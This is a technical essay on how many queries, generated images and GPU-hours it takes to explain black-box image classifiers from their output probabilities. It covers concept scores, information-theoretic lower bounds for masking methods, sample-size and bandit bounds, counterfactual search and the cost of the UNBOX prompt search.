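# Query budgets and computing cost of explaining image classifiers from their output probabilities

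## What is counted: queries, generated images and computing time

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of its C classes. Many research classifiers have 1,000 classes because their training data is ImageNet-1K, a public collection of labelled photographs. For a photograph of a swimmer face down in a clear sea, such a classifier might return 0.62 for "snorkel", 0.11 for "scuba diver" and very low probabilities for the other classes.

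An image classifier's output probabilities come without reasons. One family of explanation methods tries to supply them as concepts, meaning visual properties that people can name, such as "water", "smiling" or "snow". The owner of a classifier can look for these concepts inside the model. Outsiders usually can't, because companies sell classifiers as online services that run on the provider's machines and return only the answer for each picture a customer sends. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists what customers can't see: the architecture, the learned weights, the training data and the gradients (how fast the output changes as the input or the weights change). *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, calls this situation the norm for deployed systems.

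With output-only access, an explanation method can only send images to the classifier and compare the output probabilities. A query is one image sent to the classifier, together with the output it returns. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes this approach as trading model access for repeated queries. Further analysis of stored outputs requires no new queries.

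### One prediction or a whole class

Carnemolla and colleagues found that ResNet50, a widely used image network, often gives a high "snorkel" probability to pictures of water, waves or marine animals, rather than to the snorkel itself. The finding is qualitative, since they ran a search that uses only output probabilities and then looked through the highest-scoring generated images and words, along with heat maps that require access to the network's internals. It is still a convenient example because one could want to know two different things about it.

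A local explanation covers why a classifier gave one particular photograph a probability of, say, 0.62 for "snorkel", while a global explanation covers what makes it answer "snorkel" in general. The local explanation might be that the sea in the photograph raised the probability enough for the classifier to choose "snorkel". The global explanation would be that water raises the snorkel probability across many photographs, which takes many photographs to establish. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider global explanations more informative for judging a model's robustness and deciding whether to deploy it.

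Explanations also take different forms. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains one prediction with a map of important pixels. The method makes many copies of the photograph, darkens random patches in each, and records the probability of the class being explained for every copy. It then averages the masks (the patterns of visible and darkened areas), weighted by those probabilities, so a pixel is bright on the map if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. For the swimmer, the map might highlight the sea, but a person still has to decide whether that means water, the colour blue or the outline of the body. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) puts the number of forward passes needed for a RISE map at around 8,000 per image, and each pass is a query if the classifier sits behind a service.

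A concept score does the naming in advance. It is a number that says how much a concept changes the probability of a class. In Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, it is a plain subtraction:

concept score for one image = P(class | original image) − P(class | image with the concept hidden)

If masking the water lowers the snorkel probability from 0.62 to 0.20, water scores 0.42 for that photograph. To score the concept for the whole class, Tokas and colleagues average over 50 images that show the concept strongly, then divide by the spread of the 50 scores so that concepts with inconsistent scores rank lower. This division needs no further queries. Russo and colleagues compute the same difference, but always for the class that the classifier predicted for the original picture, and they fill the gap with plausible background instead of a mask. A language model proposes concepts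 separately for each picture, so the number of queries varies between pictures.

Goyal and colleagues had earlier given the idea a formal definition. For a classifier output f(I) on an image I and a concept C₀ that is either present (1) or absent (0):

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept by intervention and leaving everything else unchanged. The last condition matters most. In one experiment, a network was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring the bars did not change its predictions, and the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an older method that finds concepts in a network's internal activations, gave colour a score of 1.0.

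The same condition can fail in the snorkel example. A mask over the water may also cover half the snorkel, and the drop in probability then reflects the loss of both. More queries won't fix this, because the problem is in the masked images.

### Levels of access

The subtraction above assumes that the service returns the target class's probability every time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when it doesn't. The paper is about attacks, in which someone alters a picture imperceptibly so that the classifier assigns it a wrong class, but its definitions also apply to explanation.

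With a **full probability vector**, every query returns P(y | x) for all classes y, so only the model's internals are hidden. A method can track the snorkel probability as it falls from 0.62 to 0.20 or rises from 0.0004 to 0.0009, and each query also returns the probabilities of the other 999 classes.

With **top-k output**, the service returns scores only for the k highest classes. These scores may not be probabilities. Google Cloud Vision, the example that Ilyas and colleagues give, returned "confidence scores" that did not sum to one, for a number of labels that varied by picture. An explainer loses information when the target class drops off the list. For example, if the swimmer picture scores 0.62 for "snorkel", and after masking "snorkel" is missing from a top-five list whose lowest score is 0.02, the masked picture's snorkel probability is between 0 and 0.02. The concept score is then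 between 0.60 and 0.62, which is precise enough. But if "snorkel" is missing from both lists, the explainer learns almost nothing about the concept. This most affects methods that start from an unrelated picture and gradually raise the target probability. Carnemolla and colleagues treat a change of more than 0.0001 in that probability as progress, and a top-five list would hide such changes until the class entered the top five.

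With **label-only** access, the service returns class names in order of rank, without their probabilities. In the strictest version, it returns only the top name. If the probability of "snorkel" then falls from 0.62 to 0.45 but "snorkel" still ranks first, the output is unchanged, so the explainer can detect an effect only when it is large enough to change the label.

A substitute for the missing number is then needed. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024), which deals with pixel maps, proposes the distance between the predicted class and the correct class in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. This takes little computation but is rather coarse. Ilyas and colleagues add a little random noise to 50 copies of the picture and average the target label's rank across them to get each score. A concept score from one pair of pictures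 would then take 100 queries instead of 2. Even then it might not work, because their noise was very faint. Such noise suits a picture at the border between two labels, but a clear snorkel picture would probably keep its label in all 50 copies.

Their attack results suggest how many more queries are needed when a classifier returns less information. On the same ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack took 11,550 queries with full probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label, more than 200 times the first figure. I would not expect these ratios to hold for explanations, because an attack has to search over every pixel, while a concept score compares two existing pictures.

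The number of queries can be capped no matter how much information each answer contains. The query budget is the largest number of queries that money, time or the provider's limits allow. Ilyas and colleagues attribute such caps to slow answers or a charge per query. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a study of how to adapt a classifier to damaged images, sets its budget at five dollars for each type of damage.

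### The cost formula

Queries are often only part of the bill. Some methods query the classifier with generated images, pictures that a text-to-image model makes for the purpose, and some call a language model to propose concepts or write prompts. The total is:

**total cost = queries × price per query + generated images × price per image + language-model calls × price per call**

Any term in the formula can be zero. Tokas and colleagues mask existing photographs, so they generate no images. A basic step in Carnemolla and colleagues' search uses one generated image, one query and two language-model calls. Someone who runs the image generator or the language model on their own hardware uses GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor) instead of paying a list price. The price per image is then the GPU's hourly cost multiplied by the fraction of an hour each image takes.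 The formula excludes masking or filling in a photograph, though a heavy editing model also uses GPU time.

For example, the snorkel class might have a list of ten concepts, such as water, waves and fish. Each concept gets 20 pairs of pictures, and each pair has one picture with the concept and one without it.

10 concepts × 20 pairs × 2 pictures = 400 queries (arithmetic)

The count assumes that each query returns a full probability vector and that no picture is shared between concepts or sent twice. The costs below use invented prices of 0.1 cent per query, 1 cent per generated image and 1 cent per language-model call. If the explainer already owns the photographs, the only cost is $0.40 for the queries. If a text-to-image model has to make all 400 pictures and a language model writes the prompts in one call per concept, the total is $4.50: $0.40 for the queries, $4.00 for the pictures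 and $0.10 for the prompts.

The number of queries also depends on whether the concepts share photographs. If the same 20 photographs show all ten concepts, each original needs only one query, and the total falls from 400 to 20 + 200 = 220. Explaining a single photograph with ten concepts takes 11 queries, one for the original and one for each removal. One RISE map for that photograph would take around 8,000 queries, 20 times as many as the 400-query study of the whole class.

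Elapsed time needs a separate entry because, unlike money, it isn't always the sum of what each stage uses. When the concept list is fixed in advance, image generation and querying can overlap, so the total time depends mainly on the slower of the two. If, again using invented figures, the generator takes two seconds per picture, the 400 pictures take about 13 minutes. A rate limit (the provider's cap on queries per second, minute or month) of 60 queries a minute would allow all the queries in under 7 minutes, so image generation would be the slower stage. At 10 queries a minute, querying would be slower, taking 40 minutes.

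In a search, by contrast, each new prompt depends on the last answer, so the stages run one after another and their times add up within every step. Carnemolla and colleagues report about 15 seconds per step on two high-end graphics processors (H100s). At that speed, even a limit of 10 queries a minute would not slow the search.

### Why seconds do not give the number of queries

Researchers often report only computing time, so a reader who pays per query still has to work out how many queries a method needs. Tokas and colleagues report only seconds, although their timing is more careful than most. Their method took 238.0 seconds on an Nvidia A100, of which 6.0 seconds depended on the classifier under study. On an RTX 4090, a consumer card, it took 348.7 seconds, of which 10.6 depended on the classifier. The rest of the time went on work that can be reused for the next classifier, such as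 finding suitable photographs and locating the concept in them. The classifier-dependent time was about three quarters longer on the RTX 4090, though the queries were presumably the same.

The number of queries has to be worked out from the experiment's design. The experiment with celebrity faces used 26 concepts and 50 images per concept, each in an original and a masked version, which makes 26 × 50 × 2 = 2,600 queries. The procedure was run twice, for the classes "attractive" and "male", so the total is 5,200, assuming the timed run used the full concept list and did not reuse stored answers. If one network returned both classes at once and the same 50 photographs were used for every concept, 1,350 queries would have been enough. Trying seven ways of hiding each concept adds no queries, because a separate vision-language model picks the best one without consulting the classifier.

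The classifier's share of the running time depends on how fast it can be queried. On one's own machine, 5,200 queries take six seconds, or 2.5% of the total. Through a service that accepts one query per second, they take 87 minutes, or about 96% of the total if the stages run one after another (arithmetic).

Some researchers count queries. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026), which explains models of tabular data rather than images, counts every call to the black-box model during training or search. It excludes calls made once the finished explainer is in use, so a published count can be smaller than the number of queries a provider would bill.

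## The fewest queries an explanation can need in theory

A RISE map takes around 8,000 queries, but that figure doesn't show whether 800, or even 80, could produce an equally good explanation. Mathematical results can give either a lower bound, which is a number of queries below which every method will probably fail, or a guarantee, which is a number that is always enough for one particular method. The two can be very far apart, so it matters which one a result gives.

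### Bits needed and bits supplied

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derive a lower bound for explaining one picture by masking. Their model covers LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used methods that hide random parts of a picture and fit a linear formula to the classifier's answers. It works as follows:

1. The explainer divides the picture into d regions, usually "superpixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
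2. For each query, the explainer randomly keeps or hides each region. The mask Z records the choice as d ones and zeros.
3. The classifier returns the target class's probability, Y, for the masked picture.
4. Y is assumed to equal a weighted sum of the regions left visible, plus noise. Only k of the d weights differ from zero.
5. From all the masks and answers, the explainer has to work out which k regions those are.

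An image divided into d regions has (d choose k) possible sets of k regions. Identifying the right set takes log₂(d choose k) bits of information, which is the entropy of the explanation. If 5 of 60 regions matter, there are 5,461,512 possible sets, and the entropy is about 22.4 bits.

The answers have to supply those bits. Karakaya and Ercetin define the capacity C (not the number of classes here) as the most information that one answer can carry, on average, about the hidden weights when masks are drawn in the best possible way. Dividing the entropy by the number of queries T gives the rate, which is the number of bits each query must supply. Their main theorem, adapted from Jacob Wolfowitz's 1957 result on noisy communication channels, shows that if the rate exceeds the capacity, the probability of naming the wrong set is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A. This probability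 approaches 1 as the problem and the number of queries grow together. No algorithm can avoid this limit, even by choosing each mask based on earlier answers.

Reliable recovery therefore requires

T > log₂(d choose k) / C ≈ (k/C) log₂(d/k)

The approximation on the right is meant for large d. For 60 regions and k = 5, it gives 17.9 bits, while the exact expression gives 22.4, so the exact expression is safer for images divided into a few dozen regions.

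A simple case shows why the limit exists. If every answer were a reliable yes or no, worth one bit, 20 answers could distinguish about a million sets, only 19% of the 5.46 million, so the explainer would usually have to guess. It would take 23 answers to give every set its own combination of answers.

Real answers may carry more or less than one bit. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), Karakaya and Ercetin give the information from one mask as ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance), where the signal is the part of the answer that the weighted sum accounts for. The values in the last column below are calculated for 60 regions and k = 5.

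| Signal variance ÷ noise variance | Bits per query | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 326 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 1 | 23 |
| 15 | 2 | 12 |

LIME's image software sends 1,000 queries by default, and KernelSHAP's sends 2d + 2,048, which is 2,168 for 60 regions. Both numbers, like the RISE figure, are well above those in the table. It is not yet clear whether the extra queries are wasted, because choosing a row of the table requires knowing the noise, which Karakaya and Ercetin did not measure on any trained classifier.

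The bound is also loose because C includes information about how strongly the regions matter as well as which ones matter. For example, if the weights vary independently around zero, a mask that hides nothing has the largest signal variance and so the highest value in the formula, but the answer doesn't help identify the important regions. A real method could therefore need many more queries than the bound.

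Dense explanations, which give a weight to every region, need more information. If each weight lies between −B and B and the explainer wants it to a precision of δ, the condition becomes

T > (d/C) log₂(B/δ)

With C held fixed, this grows in proportion to d. For B/δ = 10, 60 regions require about 199 bits and 120 regions about 399. Finding five important regions among 60 requires 22.4 bits, and finding five among 120 requires only 27.5 (arithmetic). Most of the saving comes from assuming that few regions matter. If that assumption is wrong, the explainer produces a short list that omits regions that do affect the output.

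### Tests with simulated classifiers

Karakaya and Ercetin first tested the theory on a problem small enough to solve exhaustively, with 12 features, 2 of them important, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits of information. They gave the same simulated answers to three decoders, which turn masks and answers into a list of important features. The first tried all 66 pairs and kept the best fit. Like LIME-type methods, the second used Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero. The third imitated KernelSHAP by fitting all 12 weights with ordinary least squares and keeping the largest two.

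The exhaustive decoder began to succeed most of the time at about the number of queries where the estimated information passed 6 bits. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. So practical methods use some extra queries in exchange for a faster calculation. Checking every set is easy for 66 pairs and much slower for 5.46 million sets of five, though it would need no further queries.

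The next test fixed the budget at 300 queries and varied the number of regions. It used a standard test photograph of an astronaut and a simulated classifier that added up the brightness inside a rectangle around her face, plus noise. The correct explanation was therefore known, and the recovered map could be compared with it. The correlation between the two stayed high while the number of regions was well below 150 (d = T/2), fell quickly beyond that, and approached zero as the number reached and passed 300 (d = T).

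The paper attributes the collapse to too much entropy for the budget, but a more ordinary explanation is that the decoder was a linear regression, which at d = T has as many unknown weights as answers. If the number of important regions, k, had stayed at five, going from 150 to 300 regions would have raised the entropy only from 29.1 to 34.2 bits (arithmetic), which is hardly enough to ruin the map. But a finer grid also cuts the face into more pieces, so k rises and the entropy grows faster than that. The test doesn't separate the two causes. A related sweep with Lasso fits the theory better, since the correlation fell sharply once the entropy exceeded an estimate of the information in the answers, but those answers were again simulated from the linear model.

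Either way, the practical advice is to use a few dozen regions with a few hundred queries. In Karakaya and Ercetin's example, 800 queries were enough to locate the face when the picture was divided into about 60 regions, but not when each of its roughly 10,000 pixels was treated separately.

### What happens when the response isn't linear

The linear assumption means that hiding two regions lowers the probability by the sum of their separate effects. This is often wrong. If the water and the diver's mask are each enough to keep the probability of "snorkel" near 0.62, it changes little when only one is hidden but drops a lot when both are.

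Karakaya and Ercetin tested this by adding a term for interactions between pairs of regions, using fewer queries than regions. When random noise was the only disturbance, reducing it brought the decoders' error rate close to zero. Interactions kept the error rate above zero even with no random noise, and even when they were fairly weak compared with the linear effects. Both decoders fitted linear formulas, so the test shows a limit of linear explanations. A decoder that modelled the interactions might have done better with the same query answers.

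A deployed classifier normally returns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same picture, so there is almost no random noise. The "noise" in the formula is mostly misfit, the part of the response that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Karakaya and Ercetin treat misfit as Gaussian noise, which they describe as a worst case that gives a lower bound on capacity. If the true capacity is higher than the calculated one, the true minimum number of queries is lower than the calculated one, and a better decoder could succeed with a budget that the formula rules out.

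If the classifier's response were exactly linear and free of noise, 61 queries would be enough to calculate the weights of 60 regions, with one query on the full image and one with each region hidden.

### Switching concepts instead of regions

The same algebra would apply if Z recorded which concepts on a list, such as water, waves and fish, are present, instead of referring to parts of a picture. Finding the 5 concepts that matter in a list of 60 would still take 22.4 bits, while finding 2 in a list of 10 would take only 5.5.

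Pictures that match a concept mask can be hard to make. A computer can hide any combination of regions exactly, whereas a concept mask might require a coral reef with fish but no water. An image editor may fail to make the change, or remove the fish along with the water. The recorded mask is then wrong, and the model doesn't account for this error because it assumes that only the answers are noisy. If a text-to-image model makes a new picture for every query, backgrounds and poses also vary between pictures, which adds random noise and lowers C.

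Switching several concepts at once could still save queries when few of them matter. But most published concept scores just compare pictures with and without one concept, and the main statistical question for them is how many pairs to use.

### Sample size for one concept score

For each pair, the difference between the two probabilities lies between −1 and 1. The class-wide concept score is the average difference over all relevant photographs, which the explainer estimates from a random sample of n pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, limits the chance of a large error whatever the shape of the distribution:

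P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for n gives

n = 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so n = 2 × 3.689 / 0.01, or 738 pairs after rounding up. Each pair takes two queries, so one concept needs 1,476 queries. Halving the error to 0.05 takes four times as many pairs.

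If an explainer scores 100 concepts at 95% confidence each, about five scores could be off by more than 0.1. To have 95% confidence in all 100 at once, it can divide the allowed failure probability δ equally among the concepts. Each concept then needs n = 2 ln(4,000) / 0.01 = 1,659 pairs. This is only 2.2 times as many as for a single concept, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. At two queries per pair, the total is 331,800 queries, or 167,559 if every concept uses the same 1,659 original photographs.

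These are guarantees, and they are pessimistic. They allow for a classifier whose probability swings by the full range in either direction from one photograph to the next. If hiding a concept could only ever lower the probability, the range would be half as wide and 185 pairs would do for a single concept. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation would give

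n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 15.4

or 16 pairs, about one forty-sixth of the Hoeffding figure. For 100 concepts at once, the same approximation gives 49 pairs each.

The smaller number is less reliable because it depends on the standard deviation, which the explainer has to know or estimate. Suppose hiding a diver lowers the snorkel probability by 0.8 in 15% of photographs and has no effect in the rest. The true score is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.29. But a random sample of 16 photographs has a 7% chance of including none of the affected ones, in which case the estimated score and standard deviation would both be zero. A pilot sample followed by a larger one is a reasonable compromise, with the Hoeffding number as an upper limit.

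With the 50 images per concept that Tokas and colleagues use, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error of at most 0.38, and the normal approximation with a standard deviation of 0.2 would give about 0.06. Neither figure applies to photographs in general, however large the sample, because Tokas and colleagues select images that show the concept strongly.

### Spending queries where concepts are close

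Often the goal is only to find which concepts matter most. Measuring all of them equally well then wastes queries, because a few pairs may be enough to rule out a concept that has almost no effect.

Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts: a player pulls the arms in any order and tries to find the best one with few pulls. Here each concept is an arm, and each pull is one pair of pictures. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, describe the usual measure of difficulty:

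H = sum over all arms of 1/gap²

When the goal is to find the single best arm, the best arm's gap is its distance from the runner-up, and every other arm's gap is its distance from the best arm. When the goal is to find the top five, the gap for each of those five is its distance from the sixth-best arm, and the gap for every other arm is its distance from the fifth-best.

Suppose hiding water lowers the snorkel probability by 0.42 on average, hiding waves lowers it by 0.32, and hiding any one of eight other concepts lowers it by 0.02. Water and waves each have a gap of 0.1, so each adds 100 to the sum H. The other eight each have a gap of 0.4 and add 6.25, so H = 250. Giving all ten concepts as many pairs as water and waves need would correspond to a sum of 10 × 100 = 1,000, four times as much.

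H measures only relative difficulty, so converting it into a query budget takes more assumptions. If the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound that Kaufmann and colleagues prove comes to an average of 43 pairs for 95% confidence in this example (arithmetic). The upper bound they cite for one well-known algorithm has a constant of 292 in front of H, so it is of little use for planning. Near-ties make H much larger. If water scored 0.42 and waves 0.41, those two concepts would each add 10,000 to H, even though their order hardly matters. Explainers avoid this by accepting any concept that scores within a set tolerance of the best.

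The saving also depends on having several concepts. Kaufmann and colleagues show that sampling both concepts equally is optimal when there are only two and their differences are normally distributed with the same known spread. They also show that, in this case, the best rule for stopping early needs no fewer draws than the best fixed budget as the permitted failure probability shrinks. Stopping early is still useful in practice because choosing the right fixed budget requires knowing the gap beforehand.

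*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents an explanation method built on this idea. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to keep the classifier's answer the same almost every time. For a photograph of a beagle, it is a set of superpixels. The method keeps them, lays another image over the rest, and checks whether the classifier still answers "beagle". The precision of the set is the share of such altered pictures that keep the label, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 0.95. The method uses only the top label, so it also works with label-only access.

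The search starts with an empty set and tries adding each superpixel. It treats each candidate as an arm in a bandit problem, where each pull is one query that returns "same label" or "different label". An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly queries two candidates: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower limit. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the method, used Hoeffding bounds to decide when one candidate was better than the others.

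In practice the search keeps the ten best candidates in each round and extends all of them, so that one bad choice doesn't spoil the result. With 60 superpixels, the first round has 60 candidates and the second has up to 545 different pairs, so testing each candidate just once takes up to 605 queries. Confirming the final set adds more. Even if every altered picture keeps its label, it takes 59 of them to be 95% confident that the precision exceeds 0.95 (arithmetic).

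Ribeiro and colleagues report running times of a few seconds to a few minutes but no query counts. They warn that telling two nearly equal candidates apart can require a very large number of samples, and suggest widening the tolerance or capping the number of samples. A provider's query limit would also act as a cap, and a search that reached it would have to stop without its statistical guarantee.

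### Finding the smallest change that flips the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as "without the water and the diving mask, the classifier would not have labeled the image snorkel". The best counterfactual changes as few features as possible. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proves how many queries it takes to find one for a model with yes-or-no output and d features.

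The obvious way to find a counterfactual is to try each change alone, then every pair, and so on. With 60 on-off concepts and a counterfactual that needs two changes, this could take 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 queries. The count grows roughly as d raised to the power Δ, where d is the number of concepts and Δ is the smallest number of changes that flips the classifier's answer.

Blanc and colleagues replace d in that expression with the model's sensitivity S. For any one input, count the features that could flip the answer on their own; S is the largest such count over all inputs. Their algorithm needs

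S^O(Δ) × log d

queries. It repeatedly finds a small group of features that can settle the answer, and uses these groups to explore a decision tree equivalent to the model. The full tree may be enormous, but the algorithm builds only the branch that the input follows and the branches close to it. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since some models require at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries. The symbols O and Ω stand for unspecified constants, so the formulas describe growth and don't yield a budget.

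Changing many concepts at once can save queries. Suppose only one of 1,000 concepts affects the answer, and none is present at the start. Adding 500 at once shows which half contains the important one, and repeated halving finds it in about 10 queries. Blanc and colleagues prove that a local search, in which every query differs from an earlier one by a single feature, can't save queries this way. To succeed 90% of the time in this example, it needs at least 900 queries.

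The theorem requires a monotone model, meaning that adding a given feature can push the answer in only one direction. A class of pictures may violate this. For example, snow could make "ski" more likely when there is a person in the picture and "Arctic fox" more likely when there isn't, so its effect on "ski" might change direction. The algorithm must also be able to query any combination of features, including unrealistic ones such as a reef without water. For concept explanations, the result mainly supports testing groups of concepts before individual ones.

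### Checking an explanation from someone else

An auditor can also use queries to check explanations provided by a classifier's owner, because the owner may have reasons to make the model look fair or sensible. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data an auditor needs to find out whether such explanations match the classifier's behaviour.

In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region around an input and a simple rule meant to imitate the classifier inside that region. The auditor receives randomly drawn inputs, each with the classifier's decision and the owner's explanation. From these, the auditor estimates how often an explanation's rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a chosen fraction of its region.

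The amount of data an auditor needs depends on the locality λ, the probability that a random input falls inside the smallest of these regions. If λ is one in a million, an auditor needs about a million inputs to expect one there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data must grow roughly as 1/λ. With too little data, there are classifiers and explanations for which any auditor gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe an auditing procedure for which data growing as 1/λ is enough.

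They then show how small λ can become, using a constructed example in which the inputs lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either disagrees with the classifier on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In the second case, 1/λ is more than 10²⁸ at d = 60 (calculated here from the bound). They also argue, without measuring it, that LIME and Anchors have tiny regions for photographs, because almost no natural picture looks like a beagle's head pasted over an unrelated scene.

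This result doesn't rule out explaining a classifier through queries, because the auditor in the theorem can't choose the inputs, while someone with output-only access can send hundreds of altered pictures from the region in question. With yes-or-no checks, 185 random pictures from that region would be enough to estimate how often one explanation is wrong there to within 0.1 at 95% confidence (calculated here from Hoeffding's inequality). However, the theorem is about errors on the photographs the classifier normally receives, and masked or pasted pictures may be unlike those.

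The framework also doesn't cover concept scores or Shapley-value methods such as KernelSHAP, which don't define a region. Its logic does suggest that a claim about a whole class is easier to check than a claim about one photograph. If 5% of the incoming pictures show water, a rule about all pictures with water has a λ of 0.05, and 1/λ is only 20.

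## Experiments that search for a class description with generated images

The counts so far assume that the explainer already has something to switch on and off, such as the regions of a photograph or the concepts on a list. Someone without photographs who doesn't know which concepts matter has to find those concepts first. UNBOX, the method that Carnemolla and colleagues applied to the snorkel class, searches for them by trial and error. It writes a prompt, generates an image from it with a text-to-image model, and checks whether the probability of the target class went up. The search starts from "a picture of a random object", without using the name of the class, and ends after at most 1,000 steps with a list of five words.

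### One search step

Suppose the target class is "snorkel" and recent prompts have scored about 0.0004. The next step works like this:

1. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model, draws the current prompt.
2. The classifier receives the picture and returns a snorkel probability of, say, 0.0009. This is the step's only query.
3. The program subtracts a moving average of the earlier scores from the new one. The result, +0.0005, is the trend. Anything above +0.0001 counts as "up", anything below −0.0001 as "down", and the rest as "flat".
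4. The program also works out how far the score is from 0.01. This distance, 0.0091, is the intensity, which it sorts into "strong", "moderate" or "micro".
5. A lookup table turns the two labels into English. In this case the text would say roughly that confidence has improved but is still very low, so the next prompt should change the subject and setting a lot.
6. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads that text together with the last ten prompts and critiques and the best prompts and words so far. It then suggests a change.
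7. A second call to the same language model applies the suggestion and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

In symbols, with s for the newest score and s̄ for the moving average of the earlier ones:

trend = s − s̄

intensity = max(0, 0.01 − s)

The two signals replace the gradient that an ordinary optimiser would use. The trend gives a direction, and the intensity gives something like a step size. They contain much less information than a gradient because neither indicates which word in the prompt made the difference, so the language model has to guess.

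When a prompt scores at least 0.01, the program also tests its words separately. It drops words like "the" and "with", then generates one image from each remaining word and queries the classifier with it. If "diver above a coral reef" reaches 0.01, this adds three queries, one each for "diver", "coral" and "reef". The program keeps a running list of the five highest-scoring words, gives it to the language model in later steps, and returns it as the final explanation. The list keeps useful ideas available when the prompt changes. For example, huskies, snow and people in winter clothing might all raise the score for a dog sled class, and a prompt that changes at every step could easily lose two of them.

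However, a word can make the list on the score of a single picture. Because the list keeps the highest scores from a large number of pictures, some of its words may be there by chance. Generating 50 new pictures for each of the final five words would take 250 more images and queries and no language-model calls, which is a small addition to a long search.

### Steps, hours and queries for one class

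The search stops when the classifier predicts the target class for ten generated images in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the language model on one of their two H100s and generated and classified the images on the other. The totals below are calculated at 15 seconds per step.

| | Shortest search, no word probes | Longest search, no word probes | Longest search, 20 word probes in every step |
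|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Queries | 10 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Generated images | 10 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Language-model calls | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Time | 2.5 minutes | 4.2 hours | at least 4.2 hours |
| GPU-hours | 0.08 | 8.3 | at least 8.3 |

A real search is unlikely to reach the maximum of 21,000 queries. Every prompt would have to score at least 0.01 and contain 20 words worth testing, and the program would have to retest repeated words. Successive prompts usually share most of their words, so storing the answers would save many queries. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 prompts reached 0.01, the first had 12 usable words and each later one added two new ones, the search would need 610 word probes, for a total of 1,610 queries. The shortest search would also include some probes, because a picture that makes "snorkel" the top label will almost always have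 a snorkel probability above 0.01.

It is unclear whether the 15 seconds include word probes. If they don't, and if each extra picture took half a second to draw and classify, 20 probes would add 10 seconds to a step, and the longest search would take 6.9 hours instead of 4.2.

Carnemolla and colleagues don't report the average number of steps either, so the cost of a typical class could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range. The stopping rule gives some idea of where. Suppose the search has already found good prompts, and each new picture makes the classifier predict the target class with probability p. The average number of steps until ten successes in a row is then

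(1 − p¹⁰) / (p¹⁰ × (1 − p))

which assumes that pictures succeed or fail independently and ignores the cap.

| Chance that a picture succeeds | Average steps to ten in a row | Time at 15 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 42 | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 115 | 29 minutes |
| 60% | 411 | 1.7 hours |
| 50% | 2,046 | 8.5 hours, above the cap |

A prompt can describe a class well and still succeed only about half the time. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method from the same university by generating 100 images from each of its final prompts in each of three runs. The prompt for "miniskirt" succeeded in about 97 of 100 images, the one for "ski" in 79, and the one for "volleyball" in 55, with little variation between runs. A search that stayed at the volleyball rate would need 875 steps on average to meet UNBOX's stopping rule. This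 is only an illustration, because the test used a different classifier and image generator from UNBOX's, but it suggests that a search may use a good part of its budget confirming a description it has already found.

### Steps wasted on weak signals

The search can also waste steps at the start. With 1,000 classes, a picture of a random object might have a probability of 0.00002 for the target class. If the next prompt raises this to 0.00008, the probability has quadrupled, but the program records the change as "flat" because it is smaller than 0.0001. After three flat steps, the language model is instructed to switch to a different subject or scene, so the search may abandon a promising prompt. Each flat step still uses as much of the budget as any other. Comparing log probabilities would detect the fourfold rise without extra queries, but it would also be more sensitive to noise.

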